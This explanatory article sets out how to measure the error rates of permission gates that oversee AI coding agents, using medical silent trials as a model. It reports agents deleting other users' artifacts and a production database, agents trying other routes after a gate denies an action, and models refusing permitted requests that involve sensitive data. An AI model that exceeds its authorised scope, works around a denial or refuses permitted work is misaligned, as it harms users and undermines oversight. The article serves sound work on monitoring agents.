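McCradden and colleagues argue that the major gap in how medicine adopts AI is the lack of evidence from a hospital's own setting. Their commentary introduces the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group that is writing guidance for silent trials. They want hospitals to run more of these trials and to use them to check more than accuracy, such as whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients. Kwong and colleagues compared a model's performance by sex, postal code and ultrasound machine. Sensitivity stayed above 90% in every group, but the false-positive rate varied much more.

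The same Epic product gave very different results in different places, which supports the argument for local tests. It is less clear how much testing to require. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, says silent trials should be mandatory when adopting medical AI. But a long trial of every update would be slow. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that goes through a seven-day silent test after a minor adjustment. A week is long enough to find a broken data feed but too short to measure accuracy on a rare event, since seven days would include about four infections at the rate Ötles and colleagues observed.

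Silent trials also differ widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (corresponding author Lana Tikhomirov, Adelaide University) covers 75 articles published from 2015 to 2025, selected from 891. The studies differed in what they called the silent stage, why they ran it, and what they reported. Nearly all gave technical measures such as AUROC and precision. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians on site established about the patient, and those checks varied in thoroughness. The review also found relatively little on how people would work with the system.

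The shortage of checks against real cases is surprising, because such checks are the main reason to run a model on live patients. An AUROC calculated from billing codes can be as misleading in a silent trial as on past records. The Adelaide statement also says that no formal guidelines exist for conducting silent trials and that some trials used measures with no clinical value.

### Accuracy without benefit

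Even a perfectly run silent trial cannot show that a model helps patients. Clinicians do not see the output, so patients receive the care they would have received anyway, and the trial compares the model's predictions with what happened under that care. Joshi and colleagues point out that a model's benefit depends on how it changes decisions and whether those changes lead to better outcomes. Measuring that requires comparing care with the model to care without it, ideally in a randomised trial.

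A silent trial can at least set an upper limit on some benefits. In the 2021 Michigan data, the Epic model identified 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. Earlier antibiotics could have helped at most those 183, about one for every 38 patients with an alert, and only if a clinician had acted on the alert and the earlier treatment had made a difference. A gate's owner can make a similar calculation by setting aside the unacceptable actions that a sandbox or a read-only account would have stopped anyway. The remaining actions are the most the gate could directly prevent beyond what those controls already stop.

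Of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, according to a study by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues reported by HealthDay (2026). In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found that 70 of 86 trials had a positive main result. But many of those trials used a measure of accuracy, such as a detection rate, as their main result.

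Fosset and colleagues describe an eye-screening system that was as accurate as specialists on past images but failed in clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting and slow internet led it to reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work. A silent trial in those clinics would probably have revealed the rejected images, but it would have been less likely to show how retaking them affected the queue of patients.

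### From patients to agents

Much of this applies to action gates. A team should set thresholds on its own traffic and with its reviewers' time in mind, as the Sepsis Watch team did. It should test a repaired gate on new sessions, as the kidney team tested its repaired model on new patients. Anyone who reads the shadow log while agents are still working needs instructions on when to step in and whom to call, like those the Sepsis Watch team gave its reviewers. If a reader steps in, the team should mark that session in the log, as it does sessions with real denials.

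Sample sizes need the same caution. Kwong and colleagues treated repeated scans of the same child as independent, and acknowledged this as a limitation. Actions in a session are related in a similar way. If an agent misreads a request and then deletes 200 files, the log contains 200 unacceptable actions that all came from one mistake. Catching them all shows only that the gate can recognise one kind of error.

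Labels are harder to get for agent actions than for medical predictions. In the Michigan infection study, a laboratory test eventually showed which patients had the infection. Most agent actions have no such test. A user may not complain for months about a deleted branch, even if they never authorised the deletion, so someone has to judge the action against the request.

Medical alerts and action gates differ most once they go live. A medical alert goes to a clinician, who may ignore it. A gate's block takes effect automatically, so a correct block prevents that one action. But the agent reads the denial and may try another way to get the same result, whereas a disease does not react to an alert.

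To allow for this, a team can calculate error rates separately for actions up to and including the first would-be block in each session and for later actions. If the two sets of rates differ widely, the overall figure depends heavily on actions that the agent might never have proposed after a denial.

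## Deciding which verdicts were right

The labels used to calculate error rates from a shadow log must not come from the gate. If the team counts every would-be block as correct, the gate's false-positive rate is zero by definition.

### Why block rates and disagreements are not error rates

A gate's block rate is easy to get from the log, but it counts correct stops and false positives together. The gate in the first table above flagged 65 of 1,000 actions, and 16 of those flags were correct. A gate that flagged 65 harmless actions out of 1,000 would have the same block rate.

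Comparing a new gate with an older one has a similar weakness. When the two disagree, the log doesn't show which one is wrong. They can also make the same mistake, so a dangerous action that both let through looks like a success. Pal and colleagues therefore use Uber's block rates, and disagreements between its shadow and active policies, only for choosing examples to investigate. They calculate error rates from examples with known labels or from independently judged samples. Users' approvals are also unreliable as labels, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

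A gate can also miss every defect without its output showing that anything is wrong. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automatic quality gate on an agent that takes food and drink orders in *Catching One in Five*. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed check, so it could not have caught most of these defects.

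The choice of labels can change an error rate even when every verdict stays the same. Uber's test set includes 180 "mixed" messages, which join a valid request to a forbidden one, such as a booking followed by an instruction to send data to an outsider. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them, or about 166. Without the mixed messages, its false-positive rate was 3.6%, or about 36 of 1,004 acceptable messages. The rate rose to 17.1%, or 202 of 1,184, when Pal and colleagues labelled the mixed messages as acceptable, and returned to 3.6% when they labelled them as unacceptable.

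Because Uber's guardrail screens messages rather than actions, these percentages are weak evidence about action gates. But agents produce mixed actions too, such as a shell command that deletes both a branch the user named and a colleague's branch. Anthropic has its classifier treat a chain of commands as a single action. A team that does the same needs a matching labelling rule, and the natural one is to label an action unacceptable if any part of it is.

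### Rules that nobody stated

Users often don't state the full scope of what they authorize. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured how much this affects the gates of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each agent worked through 128 operations tasks involving cancelling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up branches and artifacts (files that a build or experiment leaves behind). Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote these tasks for *Measuring the Permission Gate* and deliberately left the authorization scope ambiguous.

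Each task has a reference answer that defines which objects the agent may change. Yang and colleagues labelled an action out of scope if any of its explicit targets fell outside that set. They recorded each gate's verdicts during the tasks. They then replayed the same actions to the gates without running them, first with the original request and then with a sentence stating the scope.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
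|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved during the tasks | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Authorised actions blocked during the tasks | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Out-of-scope actions approved on replay, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved on replay, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% (two runs) | 20% |
| Authorised actions blocked on replay, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
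| Authorised actions blocked on replay, scope stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The table shows that, under the original requests, the gates could barely tell out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Claude Code's gate, for example, blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the three gates. Verdicts also varied between runs. On three passes over the same 24 out-of-scope actions, Claude Code's gate missed 13, 10 and 16. The table can't be used to rank the products, because each gate judged a different agent's actions.

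Switching to a stronger model from the same vendor did not solve the problem. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the gate's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False positives on 224 authorised actions from a separate set of tasks rose from 23 to 134.

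More information about the targets did not help much either. The researchers tested nine models with the same checking procedure, in ten settings. The pooled miss rate was 58% with the standard inputs and 59% after they added tool outputs and details such as each object's owner.

The likely reason is that the gates did not have the rule they were supposed to apply. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment artifacts for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed deleting only the user's own artifacts, but the request did not include that limit. The agent proposed deleting someone else's artifacts, and the gate approved. Knowing who owned the files would not have been enough to judge the action correctly, because nothing in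 the request made ownership relevant.

The added sentence stated the missing rule, for example that the agent may delete only artifacts in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the authentication component. Misses and false positives both fell, as the table shows. The agents also behaved differently, and none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action when they reran all 128 tasks with the scope stated.

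These results are a best case because the researchers derived the scope statements from the reference answers, so the statements contained exactly the rules behind the labels. A real user's statement would leave some rules out. The tasks were also ambiguous by design, so unstated rules probably account for a smaller share of out-of-scope actions in ordinary work than the 132 of 143 found here.

### Gate errors or gaps in the instructions

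It seems unfair to count a verdict as wrong because the gate didn't enforce a rule it never received. *SudoBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of requests, one permitted and one forbidden, that look identical unless the model is also told who authorised what. Without that information, models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. They handled both correctly in 5.8%, which could only have been luck.

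A gate that cannot tell whether an action is allowed can still block it or refer it to a person. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, approving the deletion of another user's artifacts was an error, even though nobody had forbidden it. Some unstated limits are also obvious. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. Few people would excuse a gate for allowing that deletion just because the user had not mentioned production.

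But a gate strict enough to stop everything the user had not spelled out would also stop a good deal of legitimate work, because vague requests lead to authorised actions as well as out-of-scope ones.

A team can report two false-negative rates instead of settling the argument. The first counts every action outside what the user or organisation really allowed, and estimates how much the gate would miss under enforcement if nothing else changed. The second counts only actions that broke a rule stated in the request or in a written policy, and measures how well the gate applies the rules it has. If the first rate is high and the second is low, the team should write down its rules before paying for a better model. The second rate may be based on very few cases, though. In the data from Yang and colleagues, at most 11 of the 143 out-of-scope actions would count towards it.

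Some errors are clearly the gate's, such as approving an action that it rated low for authorization. In one replay with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating but still approved 16 of them. For 15 of those 16, its rationale mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

Other errors come from the gate's inputs. Even with a clear rule, a gate can't identify a job's owner from the job number unless it also sees tool outputs. In the common procedure with the scope stated, adding tool outputs cut the miss rate on job cancellations from 60% to 4%.

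### A labelling protocol

Reviewers should write down the authorization scope before they see what the agent did, so that they can't widen it to fit the agent's behaviour. Annotators for *MobileGrail* (2026), a study of gates for agents that operate phones, do this by using the user's request and a description of the scenario to list the permitted operations and the relevant ones that would exceed the request.

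*Coding Agents Are Guessing* breaks authorization into the operation, the object and the environment. A written scope should cover all three, along with the organisation's standing rules and a default for anything the request doesn't address. If a request is unclear, the best person to ask is the user, soon after the session and before they learn what the agent did.

Reviewers should have more information than the gate had, including who owned the targets and what the command changed, because the label describes the action and not the information available to the gate. Since flagged actions still run in shadow mode, the team can compare the system before and after and find out, for instance, whether a wildcard deletion reached other people's files. If the gate had blocked the deletion, the team would have to guess. The agent's own reasoning is better left out, as in *MobileGrail*, because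 a plausible explanation could sway the reviewer.

The gate's verdict should also be hidden from reviewers. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), a human annotator checked a model's labels for how agents had responded after a tool failed. When the annotator could see the model's label, the two agreed on all 30 cases. In a second round with the label hidden, they agreed on 29 of 32. The samples were small, so the difference may be chance, but agreement is weak evidence that a label is right when the annotator could see it. The team should also mix flagged and passed actions together, because a reviewer who receives a batch of only flagged actions can tell what the verdict was.

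At least two people should label each action independently, and the team should measure their agreement before they discuss it. Raw agreement is misleading when unacceptable actions are rare. If two reviewers each marked 2% of actions as unacceptable at random, they would still agree about 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

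Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the blind round of *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, observed agreement was 0.906 and chance agreement was about 0.375, so kappa was 0.85.

A precise estimate of kappa needs a reasonably large sample. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), another study of phone agents, two experts independently labelled 198 outputs, and a third settled the uncertain cases. The 95% confidence interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.85 for the whole sample, but 0.57 to 0.91 for the 40 borderline cases, which are the ones a team most wants to know about. If kappa is low, the usual remedy is to clarify the written rule and label again. The team should keep the individual labels as well as the final one, as *AURA-Eval* (2026) does, so that later readers can see which cases were close.

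Some actions will have no right answer. *AURA-Eval*, a test of how agents act under risk, dropped eight samples after human review. Four had no clear user request, and the other four had more than one defensible label. Dropping such cases is reasonable for a benchmark, but unclear requests are part of the real work that a shadow run is meant to measure. They need a label of their own:

| Label | When it applies | Where it counts |
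|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Every part of the action is within scope | False-positive rate |
| Unacceptable, rule stated | The action breaks a rule in the request or a written policy | Both false-negative rates |
| Unacceptable, rule unstated | The action breaks a real limit that nobody had written down | First false-negative rate only |
| Undecidable | Reviewers cannot establish the scope, or two labels are equally defensible | Reported separately |

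Even a few undecidable cases can greatly change the measured miss rate. In the first table above, the gate missed 4 of 20 unacceptable actions, or 20%. Suppose reviewers could not decide about 6 of the 931 actions listed as correct passes. If all 6 were unacceptable, the gate would have missed 10 of 26, or 38%. The team should report the range of 20% to 38% along with the main figure.

Reviewers should record severity separately from the label. Otherwise they may excuse an unauthorised action because it did little damage, as Codex's reviewer did. Models in *SudoBench* made the opposite mistake, refusing some permitted requests just because they involved sensitive data such as HR records.

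For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic had a model grade real sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The other measured harm, with 0 for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible harm to the whole company.

A shorter scale may be easier to apply, but it still needs checking. Annotators for *AgentBoundary* (2026) rated the risk of agents' tool calls from 0 to 3. Their ratings were identical 91.5% of the time and within one point of each other 91.7% of the time. So when they disagreed, they were nearly always at least two points apart, which suggests that they understood the action differently.

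### Using a model as the judge

Two people cannot label tens of thousands of actions, so teams often use a language model as a judge. The judge needs the same protection against circularity as a human reviewer. Uber gives a stronger model the agent's permitted functions and the interaction, but not the guardrail's decision. Someone then independently reviews the cases where the judge and the guardrail disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree, because two models can make the same mistakes.

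The judge also needs the written scope. Without it, a judge would mostly be guessing at the same unstated rules as the gate. In the common procedure that Yang and colleagues ran, the setting that best separated authorised from out-of-scope actions under the original requests still blocked 30% of authorised actions and missed 29% of out-of-scope ones. A clear scope doesn't guarantee a good judge. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, still blocked 38% of authorised actions with the scope stated and no tool outputs.

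Problems that a judge finds can be hard to see in its scores if the scoring form has no category for them. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent that had both a gate and a model judge, which scored only intent, brand voice and personalisation. Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 described problems with the order confirmation or the shopping cart, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice, the loosest category available. The gate never read the judge's scores, so none of this affected it. The scoring form for an action gate's judge should therefore have a field for each kind of violation the team cares about, and an "undecidable" option.

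### Correcting for the judge's errors

When violations are rare, a judge's precision falls, just as a gate's does. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Pinterest, where a model labels over a million items a day. If 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable content, about half of its flags are mistakes.

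A standard correction comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on screening tests in medicine. As before, let *p* be the true prevalence. Let *s* be the judge's sensitivity, the share of unacceptable actions that it labels unacceptable, and *c* its specificity, the share of acceptable actions that it labels acceptable. The share of all actions that the judge labels unacceptable, *m*, is made up of correct labels and mistakes:

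*m* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

*p* = (*m* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

For example, if the true prevalence is 2%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity labels 3.76% of actions unacceptable, and the formula gives (0.0376 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0176 / 0.88 = 2%. But the team has to estimate the specificity, and the table shows what happens if that estimate is off by half a percentage point either way.

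| True prevalence | Judge's raw figure | Corrected, using 98% | Corrected, using 97.5% | Corrected, using 98.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.76% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 0.2% | 2.18% | 0.2% | below zero | 0.8% |

The corrected figure is still useful at a prevalence of 2%. At 0.2%, the raw figure is about eleven times too high, and an error of half a percentage point in the specificity can put the corrected figure anywhere from below zero, which is impossible, to four times the true prevalence.

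The judge's errors distort the gate's false-negative rate even more than they distort the prevalence. Suppose the same judge labels the 1,000 actions in the first table above. Among the 935 that the gate let through, it would correctly label about 4 as unacceptable and wrongly label about 19 more. Among the 65 flagged actions, it would label about 15 as unacceptable. The gate would then appear to have missed 59% of unacceptable actions instead of the true 20%. Its false-positive rate would hardly change, rising from 5% to 5.2%.

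To correct this, the team can apply the formula separately to flagged and passed actions. It should also measure the judge's accuracy in each group, since actions that are hard for the gate to classify may also be hard for the judge.

Measuring that accuracy takes a set of actions that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this check as well as from the judge's larger sample. If the judge labels *n* actions, and people check it on *n*₀ acceptable and *n*₁ unacceptable ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

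[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*₀ + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)².

When *p* is small, the last term in the square brackets is close to zero, so most of the checking should go into acceptable actions. Even then, using a judge can give a less precise estimate than human labels alone. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.2%, the judge labels 10,000 actions, and people check it on 3,000 acceptable and 100 unacceptable ones. The 95% interval for prevalence runs from zero to about 0.9%. If people instead labelled 3,000 randomly chosen actions and the team ignored the judge, they would expect to find about six unacceptable actions, giving an interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.44%.

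The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing. When *m* is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the judge's sensitivity, so it cannot reveal problems the judge never flags. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the gate that passed all 100 conversations.

Another method, PPI++, combines the human labels with the judge's. It starts from the rate people found in their sample, then adjusts it by using the difference between the judge's rate on the whole log and its rate on that sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that PPI++ is more robust than Rogan-Gladen when the judge is weak. Fiedler also cites *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which found PPI++ more precise.

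Lee and colleagues defend the older formula because it remains unbiased when the hand-labelled cases differ from those in the log, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. That could matter to a team whose labelled cases come mostly from past incidents. If people have labelled a random sample of the log, PPI++ looks better.

The team should check the judge again when the agent changes, whichever method it uses. Fiedler had the same judge grade two models' answers to biology questions and measured the judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Fiedler shows that using one accuracy check for both models can make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that appears to rule out the truth. A team could make the same mistake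 if it uses an old check of its judge to compare error rates before and after an agent update.

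## Estimating how often the gate would stop acceptable actions

Once reviewers have labelled the log, the false-positive rate is easy to calculate by dividing the number of acceptable actions the gate flagged by the total number of acceptable actions. It is harder to decide which actions belong in the denominator and to predict how well the rate will hold next month.

### Labelling and counting

Reviewers can label every action the gate flagged for blocking in the shadow run if there are a few hundred or fewer, or a random sample if there are thousands. In a hypothetical run, the gate judged 400,000 actions and flagged 2,000. Reviewers label a random sample of 200 flagged actions, mixed in with passed ones, and find that 150 of the 200 (75%) were acceptable. At that rate, about 1,500 of the 2,000 flags would be false positives.

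The denominator of the false-positive rate is those 1,500 plus the acceptable actions among the 398,000 that the gate let through. Unacceptable actions are usually so rare that their exact number barely changes the rate. It is 0.375% if every passed action was acceptable, and 0.379% if 1% of them were unacceptable.

The 75% comes from a sample, so it needs a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. The Wilson interval works well for small rates. If *r* is the share observed in *n* cases, its 95% limits are

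(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 150 of 200, the limits are 69% and 80%, which puts the false-positive rate between 0.34% and 0.40%.

That interval covers only the error from sampling 200 of the 2,000 flags, and labelling all 2,000 would remove that error. Predicting next month's rate is harder, because the run is itself a sample of the team's work. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an AI test as a sample from a larger, unseen population. A gate's owner should treat the actions in a log the same way and report an interval even when reviewers have labelled every flag.

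The simpler textbook interval, *r* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), can be badly misleading when there are few cases. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a gate with several layers of checks, reports that its default configuration blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. For that result, the textbook formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%. At 7%, nearly every session of 100 actions would have at least one false block. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the textbook kind of interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

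### The published rate for auto mode

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of the benign calls, and the full pipeline blocked 0.4%. If nearly all the calls were benign, the first stage wrongly flagged about 850 and the second stage cleared about 810 of those, leaving about 40 false blocks.

If the calls were independent of one another, the 95% Wilson interval is 8.0% to 9.1% for the first stage and 0.29% to 0.54% for the full pipeline. Rounding widens the full-pipeline interval to roughly 0.25% to 0.6%, because a published figure of 0.4% could mean from 35 to 44 false blocks.

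Anthropic doesn't explain in the post how it decided which of the 10,000 calls were benign. If it counted all of them as benign, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct, in which case the true rate is below 0.4%. If a model did the labelling and tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier, the true rate could be higher. Anthropic also doesn't mention whether the 10,000 included file reads and other calls that skip the classifier. If half of them skipped it, the rate per judged call would be 0.8%. The post also omits the number of employees or sessions behind the calls, which affects the width of the interval.

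The figure also comes from an older version of the gate, when the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as the default. In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported how many dangerous commands auto mode caught but did not give a new false-positive rate.

Yang and colleagues tested the newer classifier and found much higher rates. Claude Code's gate blocked 37% of authorised actions on ambiguous operations tasks and about 12% on simulated banking and Slack tasks that contained planted malicious instructions. Even the lower rate is about thirty times Anthropic's 0.4%. Codex's gate blocked 10% on the operations tasks and 0.7% on the banking and Slack tasks, while Qwen Code's blocked 31% and 13%. These tests counted only actions that reached the gate, and few ordinary sessions resemble them, so 12% is no better than 0.4% as a forecast for a particular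 company. But the results show that a gate's false-positive rate depends heavily on the agent's tasks.

### What to divide by

In the illustrative snapshot of Auto-review from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer denies 7 actions, about 1% of the 720 it reviewed and 0.07% of all 10,000. The 1% measures how often the reviewer denies the requests it receives. The 0.07% also depends on how much the agent can do inside the sandbox, so a team could halve it by making the sandbox more permissive, without improving the reviewer.

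Neither figure is a false-positive rate, since some of the 7 denials may have been right. Trębacz and colleagues come closer with a sample of internal Codex sessions from March 2026, in which the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% are false positives only if the users were right to approve them. Users approve nearly everything (97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic), so some of the 0.9% were probably correct stops. Their OpenAI post doesn't give the number of requests in the sample, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval for the 99.1%.

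When a gate has many rules, its false-alarm rate can also be calculated per rule check instead of per action. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models that return a probability for each rule instead of a written judgement. Each model checked synthetic tool calls against 23 rules, any of which could stop an action. Given one-sentence definitions of the rules, a model called Jev 1.14 wrongly matched a rule in only 2.49% of checks but interrupted 77 of the 252 harmless actions (30.6%), because each action had 23 chances to set off a false alarm.

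Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules cut Jev's error rate per rule to 0.83% and its interruptions to 4.8% of harmless actions. With the same text, another model, Liquid d1-ultra, had a much lower error rate per rule, 0.23%, but interrupted 6.0% of harmless actions because its errors were spread across more of them. Beno advises builders to measure interruptions per action, which is also the more useful measure for deciding whether to let the gate block actions.

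False blocks can also be counted by task. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a gate that runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and judges the effects. They tested it on 102 safe tasks and counted a task as falsely blocked if the gate stopped its main command at least once. The gate falsely blocked one task, or 1.0%. The Wilson interval for 1 of 102 is 0.2% to 5.3%.

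If the gate fails closed, a timeout stops an acceptable action just as a wrong verdict does. The simplest way to account for this is to report two rates, one that counts only acceptable actions stopped by wrong verdicts and one that also counts those stopped because no verdict arrived. The first shows whether the rules need work, and the second shows how often users will have acceptable actions stopped.

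### From actions to sessions

People notice interrupted sessions more than percentages of actions. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a session with *n* acceptable checked actions is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ,

where *a* is the false-positive rate per checked action.

| False-positive rate | 20 checked actions | 100 checked actions | 200 checked actions |
|---|---|---|---|
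| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.4% | 8% | 33% | 55% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |

At auto mode's published 0.4%, a third of sessions with 100 checked actions would contain a false block. The ends of the Wilson interval give 25% to 42%. Anthropic needs the second stage because the first stage alone would interrupt most sessions of even 20 checked actions, as the bottom row shows. Here, *n* must count the same kind of action as the rate's denominator. If a session contains 300 tool calls but only 60 reach the gate, *n* is 60 for a rate per checked action.

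*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that a team at the software company Gusto found an auto mode denial in roughly 10% of transcripts from real sessions since mid-May 2026. That count includes correct denials, so at most about 10% of sessions had a false one. If each checked action had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly denied, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would have a false denial. Gusto's sessions may have been short, or they may have been longer, with the denials concentrated in a few of them.

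### Why false positives cluster

A gate that misjudges one action will often misjudge the next one like it. If it doesn't recognise a company's storage service, it will flag every upload there. Mistaken flags can also cluster around a user who habitually gives vague instructions, or a repository with a build script that looks dangerous. Shadow mode makes the clustering worse because the flagged action succeeds, so the agent has no reason to stop repeating it.

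Suppose a log contains 200 sessions with 50 acceptable actions each, and the gate wrongly flags 40 of the 10,000 actions. The false positive rate is 0.4%, the same as auto mode's. But 30 of the false positives come from one session, in which the agent uploads a month's reports to the team's own storage bucket, and the rest come one each from ten other sessions. Only 11 sessions (5.5%) contain a false positive, whereas the formula above predicts 18%. The average is still 0.2 false positives per session, because clustering doesn't change the total.

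Clustering also makes the rate itself less certain. Thirty flags with one cause are closer to one observation than to thirty. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which for sessions of equal length is

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

*m* is the number of actions per session, and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same session. *ρ* is 0 if outcomes within a session are no more alike than outcomes from different sessions, and 1 if every action in a session has the same outcome. Dividing the total number of actions by *D* gives the number of independent actions that would provide the same information.

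For example, suppose Anthropic's 10,000 calls came from 100 sessions of 100 calls, with a correlation of 0.05 between calls in the same session. The session size and the correlation are guesses, since Anthropic published neither. The design effect would be 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 10,000 calls would give about as much information as 1,680 independent ones. The confidence interval for the 0.4% rate would widen from 0.29–0.54% to 0.19–0.84%.

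Effects of this size do occur. On several tests of language models, Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for clustering. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9, so DROP's 9,622 questions were equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. The team has to estimate the correlation from its own data, because it can't be calculated from the number of questions or sessions.

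Real sessions differ in length, which complicates the formula. It is easier to resample whole sessions:

1. For each session, count the acceptable actions and the false positives.
2. Draw sessions at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original log.
3. Divide the total false positives in the drawn sessions by their total acceptable actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

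If reviewers labelled only a sample of the flags, each labelled flag has to count as several flags. In the run with 2,000 flags and 200 labels, each would count as ten.

For the log with the 30 uploads, resampling gives an interval of about 0.06% to 1.0%, while the Wilson formula, which treats the 10,000 actions as independent, gives 0.29% to 0.54%. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because next month might bring no such upload job or several. Resampling accounts for this, since more than a third of the resampled logs leave out the upload session and some include it three or four times.

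Beno used the same method on the synthetic tool calls, which came in families, each built around one scenario, such as cleaning up a repository. Resampling whole families 2,000 times gave a 95% interval of 13.2 to 40.8 percentage points for the fall in Jev's interruption rate. Treating the 252 harmless actions as independent would have given an interval less than half as wide.

The team should resample the largest unit within which errors repeat. If a single repository causes false positives in dozens of sessions, the team should resample repositories, and if false positives follow particular users, it should resample users. The method needs a fair number of units, and it fails if the log contains no false positives, because every resampled log will also contain none. In that case the team can apply the Wilson formula to sessions. If 200 independent sessions contain no false positives, the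 formula gives an upper limit of 1.9% for the share of sessions with one.

### Finding the workflow that is always blocked

The same invented log looks different when the team breaks it down by type of action:

| Type of action | Acceptable actions | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests and builds | 6,200 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Git commands | 2,900 | 4 | 0.14% |
| Installing packages | 870 | 3 | 0.34% |
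| Uploading reports to the team's bucket | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| All | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |

An average of 0.4% might fall within any reasonable limit, but whoever is responsible for the monthly reports could not use the agent for them. Auto mode can produce this pattern in practice. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier blocks writes to a team's cloud bucket until an administrator lists the bucket as trusted, and repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context about it. Adding the bucket to the list would probably clear all 30 false positives and cut the rate to 0.1%, though the team would need new sessions to confirm this.

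False positives were similarly concentrated in the tests by Yang and colleagues. After the researchers stated the authorization scope, Claude Code's gate made only eight false blocks across the replayed actions and the complete reruns. Seven of them involved two tasks: cancelling a job by its number and deleting a remote branch.

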